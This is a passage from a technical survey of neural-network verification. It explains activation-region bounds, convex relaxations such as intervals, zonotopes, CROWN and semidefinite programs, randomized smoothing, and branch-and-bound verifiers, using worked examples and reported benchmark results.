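The row for five inputs has the shape of the ACAS Xu networks. Having so few inputs reduces the count by a factor of about 10^52, but the remaining 2 × 10^38 is still far too many to enumerate. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and layers of, say, 256 neurons each, the geometry excludes no activation patterns within a layer, so the bound for each layer is the full 2^256.

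The formula also explains how depth can matter when inputs are few. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, the number of regions grows polynomially with the number of neurons, so a program could visit them all in polynomial time. The hard networks in *Iterated Narrow Networks* have only four inputs, but their number of layers isn't fixed, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

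These figures are upper bounds over the whole input space. A particular network may have far fewer regions, and a small domain intersects only some of them. For instance, the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.5) intersects only one of the example network's four regions.

A verifier doesn't have to visit every region, because one good bound can settle a vast number of them at once. Reluplex's proofs of the first ACAS Xu property took about 37,000 splits each on average. Splits measure the solver's work rather than the number of regions it covered, but this figure is more than thirty orders of magnitude below the upper bound on the number of regions.

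Region bounds can misrank networks by how hard they are to verify. If the 300 neurons formed a single layer on five inputs, the bound would be 2 × 10^10 instead of 2 × 10^38, so the wide network should be far easier. But in experiments with Reluplex, Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier than networks with a few wide ones. They call the experiments initial and give no measurements, so this is weak evidence about depth, but it is a good reason not to infer running times from a count of regions.

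### Why more neurons stay undecided

The cost depends more directly on how many neurons have a phase that the verifier's bounds leave undecided than on the total number of neurons, because the verifier never has to branch on the others, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains. Albarghouthi reports that solvers could handle networks with around 100,000 ReLUs by 2019, while Reluplex had failed to solve some queries on 300-neuron networks in 2017. The solvers differ, so the comparison is loose, but a large network can be easy to verify if nearly all its neurons keep one phase throughout the input domain.

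A first-layer neuron's sum is much more likely to cross zero within the input domain when the network has many inputs. Over a box of radius r, the sum can move in either direction by r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a neuron whose weights are all equal and whose squared weights add up to 1, with r = 0.1, that is 0.22 with five inputs and 2.8 with 784. This range is exact, so a better method of computing bounds would not shrink it.

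Depth adds a different problem, because errors in the bounds accumulate. Suppose the example network had another hidden layer, containing a neuron with the sum 2.75 - a1 - a2. Over the box of radius 1 around the origin, a1 + a2 is never more than 2, so the new sum is at least 0.75 and the neuron is always active. Interval arithmetic can't establish this because it bounds a1 and a2 separately. Each can reach 2, so it allows the sum to fall to 2.75 - 4 = -1.25, even though one output reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and the other only when x2 = -1. The triangle relaxation that Planet uses keeps part of this connection and limits a1 + a2 to 3, but the lower bound on the new sum is still -0.25, so the neuron stays undecided.

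The loss can compound from layer to layer. Suppose one layer computes p + q and p - q, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those values, which gives back p and q. Suppose also that biases keep every neuron active, so the ReLUs change nothing. If p and q each have a range of width w, interval arithmetic gives p + q and p - q ranges of width 2w. It then gives half their sum and half their difference ranges of width 2w as well, although these equal p and q. Each pair of layers doubles the width of the computed ranges while the true ranges stay the same, so after 20 layers the computed ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

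Tighter methods pass formulas in terms of the inputs from layer to layer instead of plain ranges, and they would make no error on this example. But they still have to approximate each undecided neuron, which loosens the bounds on the next layer. This can leave more neurons undecided there, and those must be approximated too. Adding layers can therefore raise both the number of neurons and the share of them that the verifier has to branch on.

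### Making a network harder without changing its function

Networks with more undecided neurons usually also differ in size, training and the function they compute. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, separate these effects with ReluSplitter, a tool that makes neurons undecided without changing the function the network computes.

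The tool picks a neuron that is always active over the domain. Its sum z lies between two positive bounds, and the tool chooses a number τ between them. In the simplest case it replaces the neuron with

a = ReLU(z - τ), b = ReLU(τ - z), output = ReLU(a - b + τ).

For every input, a - b equals z - τ, so the output is still ReLU(z). But both new neurons are undecided because z can be on either side of τ.

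In the example network, both neurons are always active over the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.5), and class B scores at most 2.4, so a single linear program proves stability. Splitting each neuron at the middle of its range, with τ = 1.5 for the first and τ = 0.5 for the second, produces four undecided neurons, each with a sum between -0.4 and 0.4. The triangle relaxation of all four allows class B a score of 2.6, above class A's 2.5. A verifier that relies on this relaxation now needs two case splits for a proof that previously needed none. Four neurons could have 16 phase patterns, but these create only four regions because a and b are never both positive.

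Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on problems that each could already solve within one or two minutes. They altered the first ReLU layer of each network and tripled the time limit. For comparison they also built a control network of the same enlarged size, whose extra neurons stay decided. They ran every version five times and took the median time. The table gives the extra time relative to the original network, so 1 means that verification took twice as long:

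| Problems | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | -0.07 | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | Marabou | -0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| Handwritten digits | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
| Small colour images, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
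| Small colour images, residual | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |

In most rows the control slows verification only slightly, so size alone doesn't explain the slowdown. In the last row, though, about half of the mean slowdown also appears in the control. The medians are much lower than the means because a minority of problems slowed down enormously while many hardly changed. Li and Nguyen attribute this partly to trivial problems, where loading the software takes most of the time. α,β-CROWN was practically unaffected on ACAS Xu, so extra undecided neurons don't slow every verifier on every problem.

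For the hard problems, the average times are probably too low, because a run that times out is recorded as taking only the time limit. On the convolutional and residual networks, 55 altered problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Only seven of these became solvable with a limit of 20 minutes each. All four verifiers solved all 41 original digit problems. On the altered versions, NeuralSAT again solved all 41, while nnenum timed out once, α,β-CROWN three times and Marabou 13 times.

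The experiment is good evidence that undecided neurons cause the extra computation, since the function and the correct verdict stay the same. It is weaker evidence of how often trained networks contain such neurons, because the tool inserts them. On that point, Katz and colleagues report that solvers using a plain "or" for each ReLU showed the exponential behaviour in practice as well as in theory.

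### If SAT solvers manage, why not verifiers?

SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle very large industrial formulas. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) take the view that verifiers should improve as SAT solvers did, and that the hardness proof is little guide to how hard real networks are to verify. They argue that the clauses arising in verification share important characteristics with those in industrial SAT problems, and they add several SAT-solving techniques to the verifier NeuralSAT.

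Their version, VeriStable, explores several branches in parallel and sometimes restarts the search while keeping the clauses it has learned. It also looks for newly decided neurons after every guess, since a neuron that is undecided over the whole domain may have only one possible phase in the part that remains. In a small example from the paper with four hidden neurons, quick bounds put one neuron's sum between -0.16 and 0.9, and a linear program raises the lower limit to 0. The neuron is therefore always active, which cuts 16 phase patterns to eight before the search makes any guesses. Duong and colleagues report that, with these changes combined, VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, though they call their results preliminary. NeuralSAT has kept improving, and came second in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

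NP-completeness doesn't establish how hard a given trained network is to verify, and 2^n is a poor estimate of a modern verifier's running time. But verification may still not scale as SAT solving has. A SAT solver can often work out the consequences of a guess by looking up a few short clauses, whereas a verifier has to recompute bounds through the layers or solve a linear program. Each neuron in a fully connected layer also depends on every neuron in the layer before, so a conflict tends to involve many phases and the resulting clause rules out little of the search space. The experiment with clause reuse in Marabou is consistent with this, since the solver rarely used the inherited clauses.

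## Incomplete methods: output bounds and sampling guarantees

Methods that avoid case splits run in much more predictable time than complete verifiers. Bounding methods are sound, but they sometimes return "unknown". Sampling methods run the network on random inputs and give a weaker, statistical guarantee. With one popular method, that guarantee applies to a modified classifier instead of the original network.

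### Intervals

Interval propagation gives every value in the network a lower and an upper bound. If the inputs to a weighted sum have centres c_j and half-widths h_j, and the weights are w_j with bias b, the sum has

centre Σ w_j·c_j + b and half-width Σ |w_j|·h_j.

ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero, and the results become the inputs to the next layer.

In the example network, over the box of radius r around the origin, both sums lie between -2r and 2r. The outputs a1 and a2 then lie between 0 and 2r, so the score of class B is at most 4r. This proves stability if 4r < 2.5, or r < 0.625, which is half the true limit of 1.25. At r = 1 the bound is 4 and the verdict is "unknown", although the score of class B never exceeds 2.

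Interval bounds record each neuron's range but not the relations between neurons, so the output bound can add the maxima of two neurons even when no single input produces both.

Intervals are the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for approximating what computer programs do. It can work well on ordinary software. Urban and Miné describe the analyser Astrée, which checks avionics programs of up to a few million lines of C for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms, partly because its designers tailored the approximations to that kind of property. Neural networks are harder to analyse this way because each neuron in a fully connected layer mixes all the outputs of the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust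 Models* (2018) that interval bounds can be quite weak on general networks, but they found that suitable training makes the bounds tight.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the relations that intervals discard. It writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between -1 and 1. For the example network, x1 = r·e1 and x2 = r·e2, so

z1 = r·e1 + r·e2 and z2 = r·e1 - r·e2.

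Weighted sums stay exact in this form. Adding z1 and z2 gives 2r·e1, because the two e2 terms cancel.

An undecided ReLU has a bend, which the form can't express. The method therefore encloses the neuron in a band between two parallel lines. If the sum z lies between -2r and 2r, the band is z/2 ≤ a ≤ z/2 + r, and a new unknown records the position within it:

a1 = z1/2 + r/2 + (r/2)·e3 and a2 = z2/2 + r/2 + (r/2)·e4.

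Class B's score is then r·e1 + r + (r/2)(e3 + e4), which lies between -r and 3r. The upper bound proves stability for r below 2.5/3, or about 0.833. The lower bound is worse than the zero that intervals give, because the band extends below zero even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

Every undecided neuron adds an unknown, and every later value needs a coefficient for it. With 784 pixels and 500 undecided neurons so far, passing a zonotope through the next layer takes about as much arithmetic as passing 1,285 ordinary inputs through it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists two verifiers that rely on zonotopes, PyRAT in third place and CORA in fourth. The work parallelizes well, and CORA sends batches of zonotopes through the network on a graphics processor (GPU). Both tools also split the problem when the bounds are inconclusive.

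### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation, which Planet adds to its formula, has the same upper line as the zonotope's band, a ≤ z/2 + r, but replaces the lower line with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Class B's upper bound is therefore 3r again and the certified radius 0.833, but the lower bound is zero. At the input (r, 0), both neurons output r, but the relaxation allows each to output 1.5r.

This triangle is the smallest convex set that can describe a single neuron using only its sum and its output. Its weakness is that it is applied to each neuron separately, so several outputs can reach their upper limits at once. It still preserves the link between each neuron's output and its own sum, and the links between different sums through their shared inputs.

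To draw the triangle for a neuron, the verifier needs bounds on that neuron's sum. The tightest bounds the relaxation offers come from solving two linear programs per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, and each program includes all the earlier layers. A network with a million neurons needs about two million programs. The programs within one layer don't depend on each other, so a large cluster can solve them in parallel, but few users have one.

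### Backward linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoid the linear programs with CROWN. This method bounds each undecided neuron's output with one upper line, the top side of the triangle, and one lower line, a ≥ α·z, where α can be any number between 0 and 1. DeepPoly, published in 2019, works in much the same way.

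To find an upper bound on an output, the method writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a neuron has a positive weight, it substitutes the upper line, and where the weight is negative, the lower line. This gives a linear expression in that layer's sums, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before, so the method can repeat the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. A linear expression k + Σ c_i·x_i has the maximum

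k + Σ c_i·x0_i + r·Σ |c_i|

over the box of radius r around x0, so the last step is a short calculation. For the example network,

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1/2 + r) + (z2/2 + r) = x1 + 2r ≤ 3r.

This bound is again the same as the triangle's, because the calculation uses only upper lines. The method can lose precision where it needs lower lines, because it keeps only one per neuron, while the triangle keeps two.

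The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on a1 + a2 - x1 over the same box, where the true minimum is 0. With α = 0 for both neurons, the expression becomes -x1, and with α = 1 for both, it becomes 2·x1 - x1 = x1. Both give a bound of -r, as does using 0 for one neuron and 1 for the other. With α = 1/2 for both, the two lower lines sum to x1, and the bound is 0.

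Zhang and colleagues chose the lines neuron by neuron and certified radii up to 26 per cent larger than an earlier method that used parallel lines. They also derived lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and could certify a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient methods. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe its bounds as competitive with those from linear programs and say it still runs efficiently on GPUs. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line, so a verifier can stop tuning at any point and still have a valid bound.

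### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from a different description of ReLU. The equation a = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a - z) = 0.

The product forces a to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The relaxation then introduces a new variable for every product, such as a1·a2 or a1·x2, and arranges these variables in a matrix. In the real network, one list of values determines all the products, so the matrix has rank one. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Every matrix of real products satisfies this weaker condition, and convex solvers can handle it.

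Geometrically, the weaker condition lets each quantity be a vector instead of a number, with its value measured along one fixed direction. In the example network, x1 and x2 become vectors of length at most r. Each neuron's output is then at most half the value of its input sum plus half that sum's length. The two half-values add up to the value of x1, which is at most r. The squared lengths of x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 add up to at most 4r², so the two half-lengths add up to at most √2·r. Class B's score is therefore at most (1 + √2)r, or about 2.41r, which proves stability for r below about 1.035.

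Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of neurons to show why their semidefinite relaxation can be tighter than the triangle. The triangle treats the outputs independently, whereas the matrix links them. The triangle is tighter for a single neuron, but they prove that for networks with random weights the semidefinite bound is tighter by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. They also give the first non-trivial guarantee at radius 0.1 for a moderate-sized digit classifier trained against attacks. Earlier methods had certified such networks only at smaller radii, such as 0.05.

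The matrix makes the method expensive. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs 1,785 rows and about 3 million entries, and the solver has to work on the whole matrix repeatedly. The table compares the work for each method with its result on the example network:

| Method | Main work | Class B scores at most | Proves stability for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two matrix-vector products per layer | 4r | 0.625 |
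| Zonotopes | one matrix-vector product per unknown, in each layer | 3r | 0.833 |
| Backward linear bounds | for each layer, one matrix product per earlier layer | 3r | 0.833 |
| Triangle relaxation | two linear programs per neuron | 3r | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | one large program covering all inputs and neurons | 2.41r | 1.035 |
| True maximum | | 2r | 1.25 |

### How looseness compounds with depth

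Loose bounds on one layer can leave neurons in the next layer undecided, as with the extra neuron whose sum is 2.75 - a1 - a2. They also loosen the bound on the final output. Let a3 be that neuron's output and let the network return a1 + a2 + a3. Over the box of radius 1 the extra neuron is always active, so the true output is 2.75 for every input. A verifier whose bounds leave the neuron undecided draws a triangle around it and gets a higher limit:

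| Bounds on a1 and a2 come from | Range for the new neuron's sum | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| exact calculation | 0.75 to 2.75 | 2.75 |
| triangles | -0.25 to 2.75 | 3 |
| intervals | -1.25 to 2.75 | 3.69 |

All three rows use triangles for a1 and a2 in the final step, so the difference comes only from the range in the second column. A wider range gives a larger triangle, which allows higher outputs for a3 than it can produce. With intervals throughout, the upper bound would be 2 + 2 + 2.75 = 6.75.

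In a 2019 study of triangle relaxations, Salman, Yang and colleagues identify this build-up of error from layer to layer as one cause of loose bounds and warn that it can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

That study, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), examines how much algorithms of this kind could improve. Intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly all relax each neuron separately, and none can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation solved to optimality. Other methods work on the dual problem, in which any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and the solver looks for the best one. The study proves that, for ReLU networks, the best bound these methods can reach equals the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

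To find out whether this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table covers digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An image counts as an error if the network gets it wrong or if some image in the box around it changes the answer. The last three columns give the percentage of test images for which each method couldn't rule out an error:

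| Training | Radius | Errors an attack found | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangle bounds | Faster linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| against attacks | 0.03 | 4.17 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| for tight bounds | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

In the third row, the mixed-integer solver proved stability for at least 27 per cent of the test images where the best triangle bounds failed. The relaxation itself causes that gap. The solver had an hour per image and often ran out of time on the first three networks, so the full gap may be larger. Solving every linear program to optimality gained about 10 percentage points over the faster bounds.

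They also searched for the largest certifiable radius around ten images of digits. On networks not trained for tight bounds, the distance at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. This comparison is weaker evidence because the sample is small and the attack may have missed closer counterexamples.

The last row shows that the limit depends on the network. On a network trained for tight bounds, the triangle relaxation came within 3 points of the exact answer.

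### Getting past the triangle

The limit applies to relaxations that describe a neuron by two numbers, its sum and its output. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time but describes its output in terms of all the values that feed into it. In the example network, x1 is at most r, so

a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ x2 + r and a2 = ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ r - x2.

Adding these gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2r, the true maximum, so the network is provably stable for every r below 1.25 without case splits. The triangle can't express these inequalities because x2 appears in them separately from the sum. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many of them, but the method can quickly find the ones that a given solution violates and add only those. The faster of its two algorithms gave tighter bounds than the best the triangle allows.

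Other methods relax several neurons together. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compares which functions each relaxation can bound exactly when the network computing the function can be chosen freely. For piecewise-linear functions of one input, the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations can be exact if the function is convex, while a multi-neuron relaxation can be exact for any such function, using a single-layer network. With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds even for the maximum of the two, whichever ReLU network computes it.

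*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) considers the network x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2), which computes the maximum of two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output is never more than 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Adding the inequality ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 - x2, which involves all the values entering the layer, lowers the bound to exactly 1. More generally, the paper proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction isn't a practical method because it builds the exact bounds into the network, which requires knowing them in advance.

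Their main result is that even a relaxation that handles every neuron in a layer together is incomplete, and its error can be arbitrarily large. They illustrate this with a network whose first hidden layer has outputs u1 and u2. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, but when both outputs are positive, their sum never exceeds 1. Any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which the network never produces. The next layer computes |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but it would be 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation can't give a lower bound above 0.

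Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network, because for any fixed share of the layers below 100 per cent, the problem remains for some network. Mao and colleagues have had these proofs formalized in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. They conclude that no convex relaxation can be a complete verifier by itself, and that relaxations should be used within branch and bound. When used this way, the stronger relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and on one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

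Stronger relaxations also take longer to compute, which can cancel the benefit. Shmuel and Katz compared their version of Marabou, which adds multi-neuron constraints for a few chosen neurons, with one that adds them almost everywhere. Each version used its own bounds at the start and then searched with DeepPoly bounds, with a limit of almost four hours per query:

| Starting bounds | Queries solved, out of 344 | Average time per solved query |
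|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| multi-neuron constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| multi-neuron constraints almost everywhere | 94 | 4,622 s |

The number of constraints grows quickly with group size. A group of two neurons needs 4, a group of three needs 20 and a group of four needs 72, so the experiments used groups of two or three. On one network, which combined ReLU with multiplication and softmax, the thorough version solved all 36 queries, against 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly. But on many easy queries plain DeepPoly was the fastest, because its bounds were already good enough.

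### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets guarantees for large networks using only their outputs. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which assigns x the class the original network is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. The method estimates this class by running the original network on many noisy copies of x and taking the most common answer.

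Suppose there are two classes and the network answers A on noisy copies of x0 with probability p, which is more than one half. An attacker moves x0 by a Euclidean distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies of the new point overlap with those of x0, so the probability of A can fall only gradually as d grows.

The worst case is a network that answers A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the move heading straight for the boundary. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement with the same p loses more support. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For class A to have probability p at x0, the boundary must lie at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p). After the move it is closer by d, and class A's probability is

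Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - d/σ).

This stays above one half as long as

d < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. For more than two classes, the same formula holds if all classes other than A are treated as one.

For the example network at the origin with σ = 0.5, class A has a probability of about 0.9936, which gives a guaranteed radius of 1.245. The nearest input that fails is (1.25, 0), so this radius is almost as large as possible. The boundary near that input is straight, as the formula assumes.

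The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it but deploys the original network to save time has no guarantee. Suppose the original network also output B on a disc of radius 0.001 around (0.1, 0). Only about two noisy copies in a million would land on the disc, so the smoothed radius would hardly change, but the original network would have a counterexample at a distance of about 0.1.

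The probability p also has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If all n noisy copies get the answer A, then p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9 per cent confidence. Showing that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies, all of which must agree. If 100,000 copies all agree, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. A million would raise the radius only to 2.17. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p.

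Smoothing also slows classification, because the deployed system has to run the network many times for every input. It can only estimate which class wins the vote, so careful implementations return no prediction when the vote is too close.

### Random tests and conformal prediction

The simplest use of sampling is to test the original network on random inputs from the domain. If a share q of the domain fails, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 - q)^n. This probability falls below 5 per cent once q exceeds about 3/n, so after n passes a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3/n of the domain fails. After a million passes, the bound is about three in a million, regardless of the network's size.

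A sampling guarantee does not cover the worst case. At r = 1.251, the example network is unstable, but only about 0.04 per cent of the box fails. A thousand random tests have a 67 per cent chance of missing all of it. The tester would then report, correctly, that no more than 0.3 per cent of the box fails, but an attacker would need only one failing input, such as (1.251, 0). The share that fails also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Drawing uniformly from a box around an image adds noise that looks like static, which may not resemble the changes that a camera produces.

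Conformal methods make a similar claim about the size of an output. The user draws n inputs at random, computes a score for each and sorts the scores. The score of a new input drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, so it is at most the k-th smallest score with probability at least k/(n + 1). For example, if the user draws 99 inputs from the box around the origin, the class B score of the next random input is at most the 95th smallest class B score with probability at least 95 per cent.

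That probability is an average over random draws of both the 99 inputs and the new one, so the limit computed from a particular set of 99 may hold less often. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, because they aren't drawn at random. The verifier NNV entered the 2025 competition with a conformal method alongside its exact and bounding ones. Its developers say the conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

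### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes. The best-known guarantees at this scale come from smoothing and use Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 71 per cent at the same radius by using an image-generating model to remove the added noise before classification.

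Both figures describe smoothed classifiers and hold with a stated confidence for each image. An image counts towards them only if the classifier also labels it correctly. They don't show that an ordinary network's classification would stay the same under every small change to 71 per cent of photographs.

Bounding methods provide a stronger guarantee, a proof about the network itself, but they have had much less success at this scale. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues described their network as the largest anyone had verified with non-vacuous bounds on a reduced version of ImageNet, and they had trained it specifically for interval bounds.

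The two kinds of radius are also hard to compare. A full-size ImageNet photograph usually enters a network as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows one number to change by half its range if the others stay fixed. If all of them change equally, each can move by only 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one grey level. A box of radius 1/255 lets every number move by a full grey level, and its corners are at a Euclidean distance of 1.52. A smoothing guarantee at 0.5 therefore doesn't cover the whole box, and a proof for the box doesn't cover a change of 0.5 in a single number.

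## Complete verification by bounding and splitting

A bound that is too loose over a whole domain may be tight enough over each half of it. Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced in 1960 for optimization problems, uses this fact to turn an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier. It splits the problem only where the bound is inconclusive.

Write m(x) for the lead of class c over its strongest rival on input x. The network is stable if the minimum of m over the domain is above zero. A relaxation gives a lower bound on that minimum, and running the network on any input gives an upper bound. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole domain, and repeats four steps:

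1. Take a subproblem from the list. If the list is empty, report "proved".
2. Compute a lower bound on m over the subproblem. If it is above zero, discard the subproblem, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network on promising inputs. If m is zero or less on one of them, report "refuted".
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

A split either halves the range of one input or fixes the phase of one undecided neuron. The two resulting parts together cover the original subproblem, so proving the property on both parts proves it for the original subproblem.

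The counterexample search in step 3 can save a lot of time. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, describe VeriNet, a verifier that starts this search at the input where the relaxation violates the property. If the real network doesn't violate the property there, VeriNet continues the search from that input by gradient descent. On three networks that classify digits, it refuted stability 453 times, each in under a second, and needed to split in only one of those cases. Neurify, an earlier verifier without this search, reached a one-hour time limit on several of the same cases.

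### The search tree for the example network

In the example network, class A always scores 2.5, so a subproblem is proved once the upper bound on class B's score is below 2.5. With the triangle relaxation at r = 1, the search goes like this:

```
whole box: B at most 3
|-- neuron 1 inactive: B at most 2, proved
`-- neuron 1 active: B at most 3
    |-- neuron 2 inactive: B at most 2, proved
    `-- neuron 2 active: B at most 2, proved
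```

With neuron 1 inactive, class B's score is a2, which is at most 2. With neuron 1 active, a1 is exactly x1 + x2, but a2 can still be as large as (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 under the triangle relaxation. The upper bound on the score is then 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is 3 at (1, 1). Splitting on neuron 2 removes the remaining error. The score is x1 + x2 when neuron 2 is inactive and 2·x1 when it is active, and neither exceeds 2.

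The proof has three leaves, whereas listing the phase patterns would take four cases. The difference grows with the number of neurons that the search never splits on. In a network with 300 undecided neurons, a branch proved after 20 splits covers 2^280 phase patterns.

At r = 1.3 the search ends without splitting. The relaxation's bound, x1 + 2.6, is largest where x1 = 1.3. If the verifier tries (1.3, -1.3), the network gives class B a score of 2.6, so this input is a counterexample.

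### When the search is certain to end

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that their method is complete for ReLU networks. As with Reluplex, a branch can split on each neuron at most once, and a linear program can decide the remaining problem when every neuron's phase is fixed.

This argument requires the check at each leaf to be exact and to include the constraints from the splits. Suppose a user wants to prove that class B's score in the example is never below -0.5. With both neurons active, the score is 2·x1, and its minimum over the whole box is -2. But both neurons are active only where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0, and adding these inequalities gives 2·x1 ≥ 0. A verifier that computed its bound over the whole box would ignore these constraints and return "unknown" even after splitting on every neuron.

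The verifier must also be able to split on any undecided neuron. On one convolutional digit classifier, Neurify skipped the convolutional layers and began splitting at the fully connected ones. Henriksen and Lomuscio report that this made it incomplete on that network, and it reached no verdict on many images. Rounding can also prevent a verifier from reaching an answer. VeriNet returns a separate verdict, "underflow", when it has split every neuron but its arithmetic is too imprecise to decide.

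No finite number of phase splits makes a sigmoid linear, so VeriNet is sound but not complete for sigmoid networks. Splitting inputs has a similar limitation even with ReLUs, because a neuron can stay undecided in an arbitrarily small box. The relaxation error shrinks with the box, however, so enough splits will prove stability if the smallest lead is positive. If the smallest lead is exactly zero, the search may continue forever without finding an input where the scores tie.

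### SMT and mixed-integer solvers as branch and bound

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, by Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), shows that complete verifiers from separate research traditions perform essentially this search. They differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they compute bounds. The table covers four earlier verifiers and two that Bunel and colleagues built by combining their parts:

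| Verifier | Splits on | Choice of split | Bounding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | neurons | a neuron it has repaired too often | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u |
| Planet | neurons | no priority rule | triangle relaxation |
| ReluVal | inputs | estimated influence, from gradients | linear formulas in the inputs |
| Neurify | neurons | estimated influence, from gradients | linear programs |
| BaBSB | inputs | quick trial of every input | linear programs |
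| BaBSR | neurons | quick estimate for every undecided neuron | linear programs |

Mixed-integer solvers also bound and split. They split by setting a neuron's variable d to 0 or 1, and they compute bounds by letting the remaining d variables take any value between 0 and 1.

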